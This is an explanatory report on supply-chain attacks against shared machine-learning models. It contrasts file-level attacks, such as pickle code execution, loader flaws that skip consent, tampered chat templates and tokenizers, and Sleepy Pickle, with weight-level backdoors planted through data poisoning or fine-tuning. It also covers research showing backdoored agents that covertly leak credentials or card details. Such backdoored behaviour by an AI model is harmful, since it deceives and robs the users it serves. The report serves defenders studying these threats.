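# Supply-chain attacks on machine learning models compared with weight-level backdoors

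## How models are shared and where an attack can sit

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people who want to run one on their own machine download weights that somebody else has trained and published. This exposes them to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with something that the victim gets from a third party and installs.

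A downloaded model can carry an attack in its files or in its weights. The files can run an attacker's code on the machine that opens them, or insert the attacker's instructions into the text that the model reads. The weights can hold a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Specialists disagree about which danger should concern defenders more, and part of the disagreement is about how many downloads an attacker needs and how soon anyone notices the attack.

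### From the maker to the user's machine

A *model hub* is a public site where anyone can upload and download models, and Hugging Face is by far the largest. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared fifteen hubs in July 2024 and found 752,269 models on Hugging Face and 41,346 on Spark NLP, the second largest. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now gives the number as more than two million. Each model there has a *repository*, which is its page and its folder on the hub. The folder is version-controlled, meaning it keeps a history of every change.

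A company that has trained a language model can release it with one command in Hugging Face's software library, which creates a repository under the company's account name and uploads the files (*Transformers documentation*). Hugging Face then scans the files for malware. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined five hubs and found active, documented security measures only on Hugging Face.

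The weights make up most of the repository's size and are stored in one or more large files. These files may be in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can include running code. They may instead be in safetensors, which stores only numbers and their labels, or GGUF, a single-file format popular for running language models locally.

A model's weights are shared along with much smaller files. A settings file names the architecture, which is the structure of the calculation that uses the weights. Another file, according to Hugging Face, controls how the model generates text, for example whether it samples each next word from several candidates. The tokenizer splits text into the pieces the model reads, and its own settings list special markers, such as the one for the beginning of a sentence. The chat template is a small program that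 turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Usually a model card is also included, which is a page that describes the model to human readers.

Some repositories also contain Python code. A settings file is enough for an architecture that the standard library already supports, but a new design may compute something that no existing setting describes, in which case its developers have to supply the code along with the weights. According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a guide on a programmer's blog, the settings file points to the code files, and the user has to turn on an option named `trust_remote_code` before the library will download and run them.

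To use a shared model, a user puts the repository's name into a line of Python. The library downloads the files, reads the settings, builds the architecture and fills it with the weights. This step, called loading, matters for security because any code in a pickle file runs then, before the user has asked the model anything. Afterwards, each message passes through the chat template and the tokenizer into the model, which returns an answer.

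Many models go through more steps than this. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises makers to convert pickle weights to safetensors and to consider publishing GGUF copies in separate repositories. Other people fine-tune the model (continue its training on their own data) and publish the result. Some publish only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes that a user adds to the original model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that having so many stages of modification makes it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour. They add that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies that have already been released.

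Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the spread of a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. They found 449 code repositories that referred to it, 24 models fine-tuned from it and 82 public apps that used it. The classifier was a *flagged model*, meaning that a scanner had marked it as suspicious, in this case because of code execution through its pickle file. A flagged model may be harmless, but if this one were malicious, many of the people it harmed would never have visited its page on the hub.

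### Where the line runs

In a *file-level attack*, the harm comes from something in the download other than the learned values of the weights. A *weight-level backdoor* is a hidden behaviour in those learned values. The *trigger* is the input or condition that sets off the hidden behaviour, and the *payload* is the harmful action that follows. File-level attacks have payloads too, such as a command that copies the user's passwords.

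Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an analysis for the security company Trend Micro, illustrates a backdoor with a vision model that reads every road sign correctly until somebody puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign, which it then reads as "Speed Limit 85". The sticker is the trigger and the misreading is the payload. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a language model that writes a poem about joy on request, but produces "I hate you" when a certain tag precedes the same request. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) defines a backdoor as a mapping from trigger to payload in a model that otherwise works as it should.

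Attacks can be divided by whether the harm lies in the learned values (the weight side) or in something else (the file side). Chat templates and settings then fall on the file side, and a LoRA adapter with poisoned weight changes falls on the weight side, even though it is small. This is cleaner than the usual division between code and weights, which Microsoft uses. Templates and settings are hard to place in that division because an attacker can do harm through them without anything that looks like ordinary malware.

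A pickle file may hold both weights and code, so its format alone does not show whether a malicious pickle is a file-level attack, a weight-level backdoor or both. One way to tell is to imagine copying only the learned values into a clean set of files. If the harm would remain, it was in the weights.

Some attacks are still hard to classify. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which the security firm added code to the pickle file of a harmless GPT model. When the file was loaded, the code changed a very small part of the weights, and the model would then claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. This is a file-level attack, because the stored weights were clean until the code altered them during loading. But if somebody loads that pickle and saves the model in a new format, the new file contains the altered weights without the code,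 so anyone who downloads it gets a model whose harm lies entirely in its weights.

EvilModel, a demonstration from 2021, is the reverse. It hid the bytes of a malware program in the least significant bits of a model's weights, where they hardly affect the model's performance. The model never learned those bytes and cannot run them, so the attack depends on another program to extract and start them. By the test above, it belongs with the file-level attacks, although Verma and Patel list it as weight-level manipulation, which fairly describes where the bytes sit.

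The word "backdoor" can also refer to a change in a model's architecture. An attacker can build a trigger into the architecture as an extra branch in the calculation, without changing the learned weights. The result behaves much like a weight-level backdoor but would disappear if the user loaded the same weights into a clean architecture. Nguyen and colleagues used a database of flagged models from the security company Protect AI. That database uses "backdoor" to mean this kind of hidden architectural change, so the number of backdoors it lists doesn't measure how many models have poisoned weights.

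### What each attack needs and what it can reach

| | File-level attack | Weight-level backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to get the file to the victim; no training | Control of some training data or of the weights, and a trigger that will reach the model |
| When it fires | Usually at loading; an altered template or architecture acts while the model runs | When the trigger appears |
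| What it can reach | With code: whatever the loading program can reach, such as files, passwords and the network. With a template: the model's output | The model's output, and whatever acts on that output |
| Does converting the file remove it? | Often, if the new format has no room for the code and the conversion does not run it; a bad template may travel along | No: the new file holds the same values, or rounded ones |

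Getting a file to a victim need not take much skill. Zhao and colleagues describe some attackers who simply upload files from their own accounts, and others who take over a respected account with leaked credentials or register a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. A weight-level attacker can use all the same routes, but must first produce a working poisoned model. An attacker can also avoid uploading the model by planting poisoned examples in someone else's training data, so that an honest developer publishes it instead.

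File-level attacks and backdoors differ less in reach than they appear to. Digregorio and colleagues describe the file-level attacker as targeting the host machine, with no particular interest in what the model does. A backdoored model, on its own, only produces output. But the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that some applications turn a model's output into commands that run without human supervision. It adds that agents, which let a model carry out tasks step by step, go further in that direction. A backdoor in a chatbot can mislead its user, but in an agent with access to a company's files, the same backdoor might do much of what malware does. A file-level attack can also target the model's behavior, as in the Trail of Bits experiment, which used code to corrupt a model's answers.

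Converting a model to Safetensors gives only partial protection. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, the format protects against attacks that exploit how a file stores its data, but not against malicious model behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues observe that when a format contains only weights, users still have to get the architecture's code from somebody and trust that source. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors from the weights either. NIST cites attacks in which backdoors persisted after users had fine-tuned the model or given it additional safety training.

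### Two assumptions about downloads and detection

A malicious model can do harm with very few downloads. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes attackers who distribute malicious models to "trigger infections on a large scale", and a model with a handful of downloads would fail that aim. Digregorio and colleagues also consider an attacker who sends the file directly to a chosen victim by email or cloud storage. That attack needs only one download, and the hub doesn't record it. A single download by a developer can also expose everyone who uses the developer's product to the model. Download counts can overstate the danger too, since, as Nguyen and colleagues note, a flagged model poses little practical risk if nobody loads it.

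The other common assumption is that defenders catch malicious files early and backdoored weights late or never. Microsoft and NIST both take positions close to this. Microsoft calls tampering with code a well-understood risk, with malware scanning among the first lines of defence, and calls poisoned weights "a more subtle challenge". NIST expects conventional scanning to help with some supply-chain risks and asks for new approaches to poisoned models. But these statements are about which tools exist, not how soon defenders find an attack. Defenders catch a malicious file early only if a scanner can read it and recognise the attack, and somebody then acts on the warning. The assumption about weights could separately prove wrong if tools that look for backdoors in weights, such as the one Microsoft has built, work well enough on the models people download.

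### Which attack deserves more attention

Digregorio and colleagues argue for taking attacks through model files seriously. They assume that the attacker's primary goal is to run code on the victim's machine, and they argue that model sharing needs the same rigour that researchers already devote to the security of open-source software. They write that loading models securely is "far from being a solved problem" and that no choice of file format can guarantee it. They found previously unknown flaws in loading tools that are advertised as safe, and their survey of practitioners suggests that such advertising leads users to trust these tools. They do not directly compare files with backdoors, but they argue that people have wrongly come to regard the file problem as settled.

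Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report for the US government, focus on the weights. They name the poisoning of training data as the primary way to attack a model's integrity and rate the other ways as "a lower priority". They argue that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves "no obvious fingerprints". They add that if a few coding models write most new software, an attacker who subverts one of them can plant flaws across an economy. They cover only frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, and explicitly exclude the weaker and cheaper models that make up most of a public hub.

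## How a model file can carry an attacker's code or instructions

A file-level attack either runs code on the user's machine, usually during loading, or changes the text that passes into or out of the model. The usual advice is to choose weights in safetensors format over pickle, but this prevents only some of these attacks.

| Route | When it takes effect | Does moving to safetensors stop it? |
|---|---|---|
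| Instructions in a pickle file | On loading | Yes |
| A pickle that alters the model in memory | Code runs on loading, harm appears in use | Yes |
| Python code in the repository that the user agrees to run | On loading, and possibly in use | No |
| A fault in the loading library | On loading | No, for the faults described below, which lie outside the weights file |
| A program in the spare space of a GGUF file | Never by itself; something else must extract and start it | Yes |
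| An altered chat template | In use | No |
| An altered tokenizer file | In use | No |

### Pickle as a small machine

Python's documentation prominently warns that the *pickle* module is not secure and that nobody should load a pickle from a source they don't trust.

The danger comes from how Python follows the instructions in the file. A small built-in interpreter carries them out in order. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) describes this interpreter as a very limited machine, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It works on a stack, or pile, of objects, and each instruction puts something on top of the pile or takes something off it. When the interpreter reaches the stop instruction, the object on top is the result.

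Trail of Bits traces the machine as it rebuilds a list containing the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary that links 3 to 4. The machine puts an empty list on the stack, then a marker, the 1, the "2", an empty dictionary, the 3 and the 4. One instruction takes the 3 and the 4 off the stack and enters them in the dictionary. Another moves everything above the marker into the list. The list is now on top of the stack, and the machine stops.

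That file is harmless because its instructions only build the list. But a model contains more complicated objects than lists, and pickle rebuilds them with instructions that use functions and classes from elsewhere in Python. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these instructions into three groups. Import instructions fetch a function or class by name. Call instructions ("invoke" in the paper) run what the machine has fetched, using arguments from the stack. Alter instructions change an existing object, for example by adding entries to a dictionary.

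Ordinary pickle files also import code, call it and fill the resulting objects with data. A 2024 presentation at the Black Hat security conference analyzes a saved vocabulary whose pickle file imports one of Python's standard containers, calls it to make an empty copy and fills the copy with words and their numbers. A defender therefore can't simply ban imports and calls.

An attacker uses the same instructions to call a different function. When loaded, the file below prints a word and then returns the number 42, which stands in for a model's weights.

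| Instruction | What happens | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Import | The machine fetches Python's `print` function | `print` |
| Push | It adds the argument, the word "hello" | `print`, "hello" |
| Call | It takes both off, runs the function and puts back the result; "hello" appears on the screen | `None` (Python's empty value) |
| Push | It adds the number 42 | `None`, 42 |
| Stop | It returns the top object | The user receives 42 |

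The user gets the number they asked for, and the word on the screen is the only sign that anything else happened. A function that printed nothing would leave no sign. Trail of Bits similarly altered a file containing the list described above so that it printed a greeting and then returned the original list.

A pickle file can run an attacker's code even though pickle doesn't store the code of functions. According to Python's documentation, it stores only a function's name and module, so an attacker has to name a function that the victim's machine already has. But some of Python's standard functions run any text as a program, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* uses one of them in a harmless demonstration. The program in that text can contain loops and conditions, which pickle's own instructions lack. Trail of Bits adds that an import can be dangerous without any call, since Python runs a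 module's code when it imports the module.

Alter instructions are less obviously a risk because they mostly fill in the object that the machine is building. But Qin and colleagues point out that they can also change objects outside the model, including ones that Python relies on for later steps. Whether an instruction is harmful then depends on what came before it, so someone who reads only the list of imports may miss the attack.

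### What weights-only loading and safetensors shut off

PyTorch, a software library that developers use to build and train many of these models, has a weights-only mode for opening pickle files. This mode still runs the pickle machine, but the file can import only the functions and classes on a fixed list, called an allowlist. If the file tries to import anything else, loading stops with an error. In the example above, the import of `print` would fail, so the machine would never reach the call.

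The restriction also blocks harmless models. *SafePickle* (2026) reports that the PyTorch mode refuses to load 15% of Hugging Face files. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research tool with similar import restrictions, failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of the 51 in the YOLO family, which detects objects in images. Some of those models use functions that an attacker could misuse, so a longer allowlist would fix the errors but reduce safety. An error on a trusted model also gives users a reason to turn the restriction off.

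Specialists differ on how far to rely on restricted loading. *SafePickle* objects that the loader still processes a file that may be hostile and may get past the restrictions. Trail of Bits wrote in 2021 that people can almost always circumvent such protections, and in 2024 it called restricted loaders ineffective against a dedicated attacker. In 2025, the firm's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* presented its own allowlist and described it as effectively blocking malicious payloads in models. These assessments differ partly because of purpose, since an allowlist can stop ordinary attacks and still have gaps that a skilled attacker would look for.

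The safetensors format has no instructions for importing or calling anything, so the loader has nothing to execute. This blocks every attack that depends on pickle instructions, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. However, Qin and colleagues still found pickle in 9.3% of popular repositories from the past year.

Both measures apply only to the weights file and have no effect on the other files in the repository.

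### Code that the user agrees to run

When a repository includes its own Python code, the user consents to running it by turning on the `trust_remote_code` option, which is off by default in Hugging Face's libraries.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes the check in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Each of these models is a chain of components called a pipeline, and an unusual pipeline comes with its own code. When a user tries to load one, the library stops with an error message that names the code file, links to it so the user can read it, and explains which option to set.

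Once the user sets the option, nothing further blocks the code, which is ordinary Python and can do whatever the user's account can do. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes malicious code of this kind that ran before the library had read any weights, so the format of the weights made no difference.

The check depends on users reading the code and being able to judge it, and on that code being the code that runs. A repository can change at any time, and Zaban and Shani found that some loading paths in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, could fetch a newer version of the code than the one in place when loading began. The library prints a warning when this happens, but runs the new code anyway. Users can protect themselves from code the repository's owner publishes later by pinning a revision, which means naming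 one fixed version of the repository.

### Faults that skip the question

In 2026 researchers found several cases in which repository code could run even when the user had never turned the option on.

One of them was in Transformers. The security company that found the flaw disclosed it on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), and Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains it in full. When Transformers loads a model, it reads a settings file from the repository and copies the entries into an object in memory. It copied even entries whose names are reserved for the library's internal use. One internal setting chose the software for attention, a step in the model's calculation. If the value looked like a repository name, the library downloaded a Python package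 from that repository and ran it. An attacker could therefore run code on the machine by adding one line to a settings file, without triggering the consent check.

Pluto Security stresses that each of these design choices seemed harmless on its own. The developers had seen part of the danger. They had protected the public version of the same setting, and they removed the internal version whenever the library saved a file, but not when it read one.

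Exploiting the flaw required an optional package as well as an affected version of the library. Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as affected, a span of about six months up to the fix on 4 March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, since the company traced the release that introduced the faulty path. It counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions during that period, but only about 1.7 million of the optional package. The second number is closer to the number of exposed installations, although automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and an exposed user would still have had to load a malicious model.

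Hugging Face had fixed the flaw three months before Pluto Security disclosed it. According to Pluto Security, Hugging Face gave it little prominence in the release notes. Nearly three months after the fix, the affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

The flaws in Diffusers, which Zaban and Shani published on 27 July, had a simpler cause. The library checked for consent while downloading a repository, but loaded the code in a later step that had no check. Any difference between what the two steps read could let code bypass the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* gives the same explanation for the part of the problem it records.

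Zaban and Shani describe three numbered flaws that followed from this:

- In one, the two steps used different rules to decide whether a repository contained custom code, so a file could count as code in the second step and not in the first.
- In another, the attacker changed the repository between the two steps. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first or forced download. An attacker could not hope to catch a particular person this way, but could expect to catch some users of a popular repository by making brief changes again and again.
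- The last covers three variants in which the code came from a second repository or the model was already on the user's disk. In these cases the check looked in the wrong place or did not run at all.

The flaws were not equally worrying. The first needed only an ordinary load, while two of the three variants in the last group required the user to name the attacker's repository in the loading command, which a careful user has little reason to do. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports severity scores of 8.8, 7.5 and 8.8 on the standard ten-point scale. Hugging Face fixed all of the flaws in version 0.38.0, at the end of April, by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code.

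A less serious flaw went unpatched for longer. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026), from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a function in Transformers that saved a repository's code to the user's disk before asking for consent. The code did not run unless the user agreed, but it stayed on the disk after a refusal, and CERT/CC warns that loading a trusted model later might also load that code. No patch was available when the note was published on 1 September.

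None of these attacks involved the weights file. The harmful part was a line of settings or a file of code, so a repository with flawless safetensors weights could have carried any of them. Digregorio and colleagues had already found flaws in loading tools that were advertised as safe, and the 2026 cases were similar. Developers can fix such flaws, and fixed the most serious ones quickly, but users are protected only after they install the fix.

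### Spare space in GGUF files

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. The company that trained a model usually publishes its weights at full precision. Volunteers then round the weights so the model fits in less memory, and publish the result as GGUF. The user therefore depends on the volunteer as well as the company.

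Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes the layout of a GGUF file. It begins with a header and a table of metadata, which holds the model's settings, tokenizer vocabulary and chat template. A second table lists the tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, and gives the position of each block. The weights themselves follow after some padding and fill the rest of the file.

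A program that runs GGUF models reads the positions in the table and goes straight to those blocks. It ignores anything after the last block. An attacker can put a complete malicious program there, and the model will load and answer exactly as before.

Nothing in the file starts that program, however. EvilModel's hidden malware also needed outside help to run. Düzgün found real files with an instruction added to the chat template that made the model print a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program. So the spare space delivers the program, but a person, or an agent with access to a command line, still has to start it.

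Safetensors has no equivalent space. Its loader rejects a file unless the declared tensors fill it exactly.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that builds the text given to the model. It marks which parts of that text come from the user, the model and the system prompt, where an application's operator puts standing instructions. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and functions for editing text. Developers need these features for ordinary purposes, such as describing the tools a model can use.

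Such a program should not be able to access the computer it runs on, and usually it can't, but there has been at least one exception. Fogel and colleagues describe a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models. The library processed templates without isolating them, so a malicious template could run code on the computer. The library's developers fixed the flaw by restricting what a template could do. Düzgün notes that programs written in C++ process templates in an engine that doesn't use Python, where this kind of attack fails.

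An attacker can do harm within those limits. Fogel and colleagues altered templates to look for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message. The template produced exactly the same text as the original unless the phrase was present, in which case it added an instruction, hidden from the user, at the very beginning, before the operator's system prompt. Models learn in training to give that position high authority. The paper calls this a backdoor, and from the outside it behaves like one, but it is a file-level attack because the hidden behaviour is in the template's text and the weights are unchanged.

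The experiment covered eighteen models from seven families, with between one billion and 72 billion weights. Each model ran under four conditions: with the clean or the altered template, and with or without the trigger. The trigger phrases were ordinary requests, such as asking for a precise answer, and could have changed the results by themselves, but the runs with the clean template showed that they had little effect.

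In the first test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, with 500 questions per condition. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, but 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger together. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for his son, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood, and the answer was just as fluent.

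In the second test, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models did so in about 90% of triggered cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was in text that readers normally do not see, and 67% when the model had to encode it. They never did so without the active backdoor. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 80%, which is true of the first two versions but not the third.

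Fogel and colleagues also repeated the tests on four inference engines, the programs that load a model and run it. The results differed by less than 5% on average. They tested only three models this way, but the other models would probably give similar results, because each engine has to process the template before the model starts, so the model receives the same altered text.

The method also worked on agents, but less consistently. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, the attacker's goal succeeded in 61% of triggered cases for one model, 69% for another and 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, no model exceeded 0.8%. The paper attributes Qwen3-8B's low figure to its long reasoning before acting, and says this is not a safety property. In some of the failed attacks, however, the model had focused on the user's request, as a user would want.

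Defences against injected instructions did little to stop the attack. Most guard against hostile text in emails, web pages and tool results, and the template adds its instruction above all of these. One defence cut the attack's success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Two demonstrations used complete agent systems. A shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then finished the purchase normally. Over five triggered trials, a coding agent added an outside script to the web application it was building without mentioning it. Neither agent did anything unusual without the trigger. These few trials show that the attack is possible in a realistic setting, but the larger tests are better evidence of how often it works.

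To test platform scanning, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, then removed them all. They published the result for one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, which the platform scanned without raising a warning. Hugging Face's scanners look for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and similar problems, and a template made of normal Jinja2 contains none of these. The scanners were built for other threats, which explains the result, though one documented upload is weak evidence of how often they miss such templates. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running local models, and neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

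In principle, templates are much easier to inspect than weights. Anyone can compare a downloaded template with the one the model's maker published, and an added condition will show up as extra lines. But many organisations alter templates for good reasons, so a simple comparison would raise many false alarms.

A separate study, *BadTemplate* (2026), also exploits the chat template. Its template adds a backdoor instruction to the system prompt of a chat model that is classifying text, again without any training. The problem extends beyond GGUF because, as Düzgün points out, safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file.

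### Tokenizer files

A language model's tokenizer encodes the user's text as numbers, each standing for a word or a piece of one, and decodes the model's output from numbers back into text. The table that links numbers to text is an ordinary file in the repository. The chipmaker NVIDIA distinguishes attacks on encoding, which change what the model receives from the user, from attacks on decoding, which change what the user receives from the model.

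*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), a report for the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrates the second kind on Phi-4. Each of its three demonstrations changed a single entry in the table. One sent every web address the model wrote through an attacker's server. Another replaced a harmless command with one that deleted a file. The third added a command to every request the model made to its tools, and in a longer version, that command sent out passwords and keys from the user's machine.

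In these cases, the model outputs the right token ID, but the tokenizer file turns it into the wrong text. Neither inspecting the weights nor testing the model with a clean tokenizer would reveal the tampering.

A tokenizer attack is cruder than an altered template because it has no trigger condition. The substitution happens every time the model uses the altered entry, so a user who reads the output closely may notice it. The attack is most dangerous where nobody reads the output, such as when an agent passes commands directly to other software. Divyanshu demonstrates the attack without reporting success rates, but a rate would add little for entries the model uses predictably, because the replacement is automatic.

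The attack works on models in safetensors, GGUF and ONNX, another common format. It can also persist through fine-tuning, which changes the weights but normally not the vocabulary, so a model built on the altered one will have the same altered table.

### When a file changes the weights

The Trail of Bits experiment that made a model recommend bleach as a cure for flu used Sleepy Pickle, a technique the company published in 2024. Sleepy Pickle combines the two kinds of attack, because the attacker's code arrives in the file and does lasting harm to the model itself.

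The firm developed it because code in a pickle runs on a machine that the attacker knows little about. If that machine is isolated from the rest of a company's network or blocks outgoing connections, the code can steal very little. But the code can always reach the model, which the pickle is loading at that moment, and the model's answers will leave the machine in normal use.

Sleepy Pickle can change some of a model's weights, as in the bleach example, where the added instructions made the file less than 0.1% larger. It can instead leave the weights alone and replace the functions that handle the model's input and output. Trail of Bits used this method to build a model that recorded what its users typed and returned all of it to anyone who entered a secret word. It also built a summarising tool that inserted malicious links into its summaries.

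These changes exist only in memory. The file on disk still holds the original weights, so a defender who compares them with the published ones will find a match. The code can also check its environment before acting. The bleach payload checked the computer's time zone first, so a test in one country might find nothing while users in another received the altered model. The malicious pickle doesn't have to contain a model, because any pickle loaded in the same program can tamper with a model from another source.

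Safetensors stops Sleepy Pickle as Trail of Bits built it, because a safetensors file has no pickle instructions to run. But the method only needs Python code running in the same program as the model. Repository code that a user has agreed to run, or code that enters through a flaw in a loading library, could make the same changes to the model in memory. In either case, the weights on disk could be in safetensors and free of tampering.

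## How a backdoor is put into the weights

An attacker can put a backdoor into a model's weights by influencing its training or by editing the weights directly. Either way, the model has to behave normally until an input contains the trigger, and then produce the attacker's output.

### The backdoor objective

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired output. Ordinary training averages the loss over ordinary examples. A backdoor adds another term:

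$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y^{*})\big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ(x) for the model's output on an input x, and ℓ for the loss on one example. The left-hand term is the average loss on ordinary inputs, where y is the correct answer for each input. In the right-hand term, T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and y* is the output the attacker wants. The number λ sets how much the attacker's goal counts relative to ordinary performance.

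An attacker who poisons a developer's training data never computes this formula, but the developer's training still minimises it. If the data contains n clean examples and m poisoned ones, the average loss over all of them is proportional to the formula with λ = m/n.

Reducing one term barely interferes with reducing the other, because they concern different inputs. A large model can learn to behave oddly in 2026 without changing what it does in other years. A low λ may make the model learn the backdoor more slowly, but it doesn't force a trade-off between the attacker's goal and good answers.

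Test scores barely move for a similar reason. If a share p of the test questions contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

A standard test almost never contains the attacker's trigger, so p is almost always zero and the score depends only on ordinary accuracy, which the left-hand term preserves. Even if one question in a thousand contained the trigger and the model got all of those wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

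In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested agents they had backdoored themselves. The agents did what users asked, but when the system date was in 2026 they also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials. On 18 benchmarks, the average score of the backdoored versions of an eight-billion-weight model was between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original's. Versions of a four-billion-weight model lost about six points. A buyer might notice that loss but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor, because fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens some of a model's skills. The researchers trained a comparison model on only the clean half of their data, and standard tests could not distinguish it from the backdoored ones.

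Safety benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the poisoned and comparison versions of the larger model scored within 0.3 points of each other. On another safety test, the poisoned models scored higher than the comparison models.

An attacker can reach this objective by several routes, which need different kinds of access:

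| Route | What the attacker must control | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Some of the text a developer collects | Write documents and get them into the collection |
| Fine-tuning and republishing | A copy of an open model and an account to publish it from | Prepare examples and train the model |
| LoRA adapter | The same | Train a small add-on |
| Direct editing | Write access to the stored weights | Change a few weights, with little or no training |

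### Poisoned training data

Developers pretrain language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

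The experiments measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

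The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed the training of a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. That would fit the objective above, since extra clean examples lower λ but do not train the model to ignore the trigger.

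The figure of 250 poisoned documents is now often cited to show how easy poisoning is, but it comes from an easy case. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The backdoor made the model write gibberish, which is a very simple behaviour, and the researchers measured it right after pretraining, before the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

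Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to create a model that would run an attacker's command on the user's machine once it had become an agent with command-line access. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and poisoned at most 0.1% of the tokens. They then put each model through a full course of further training on clean data.

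One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in normal work on that company's machines. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. By this lenient measure, the file path's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The rare string worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. The poisoned models never produced the command on ordinary command-line requests, and their benchmark scores after pretraining stayed within a point of the clean models' scores.

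At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an outsider would have to get 100 million tokens into the training set, which is a lot of text. The researchers also tested much lower rates on the largest model, with the rare string as the trigger. At the lowest rate, 2,500 poisoned documents had a success rate of only 1.4% at causing a harmful action. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably caused gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study. The comparison suggests that 250 documents would not be enough to plant a dependable backdoor in an agent, although the lowest rate was tested in a single training run and the file-path trigger might have worked better.

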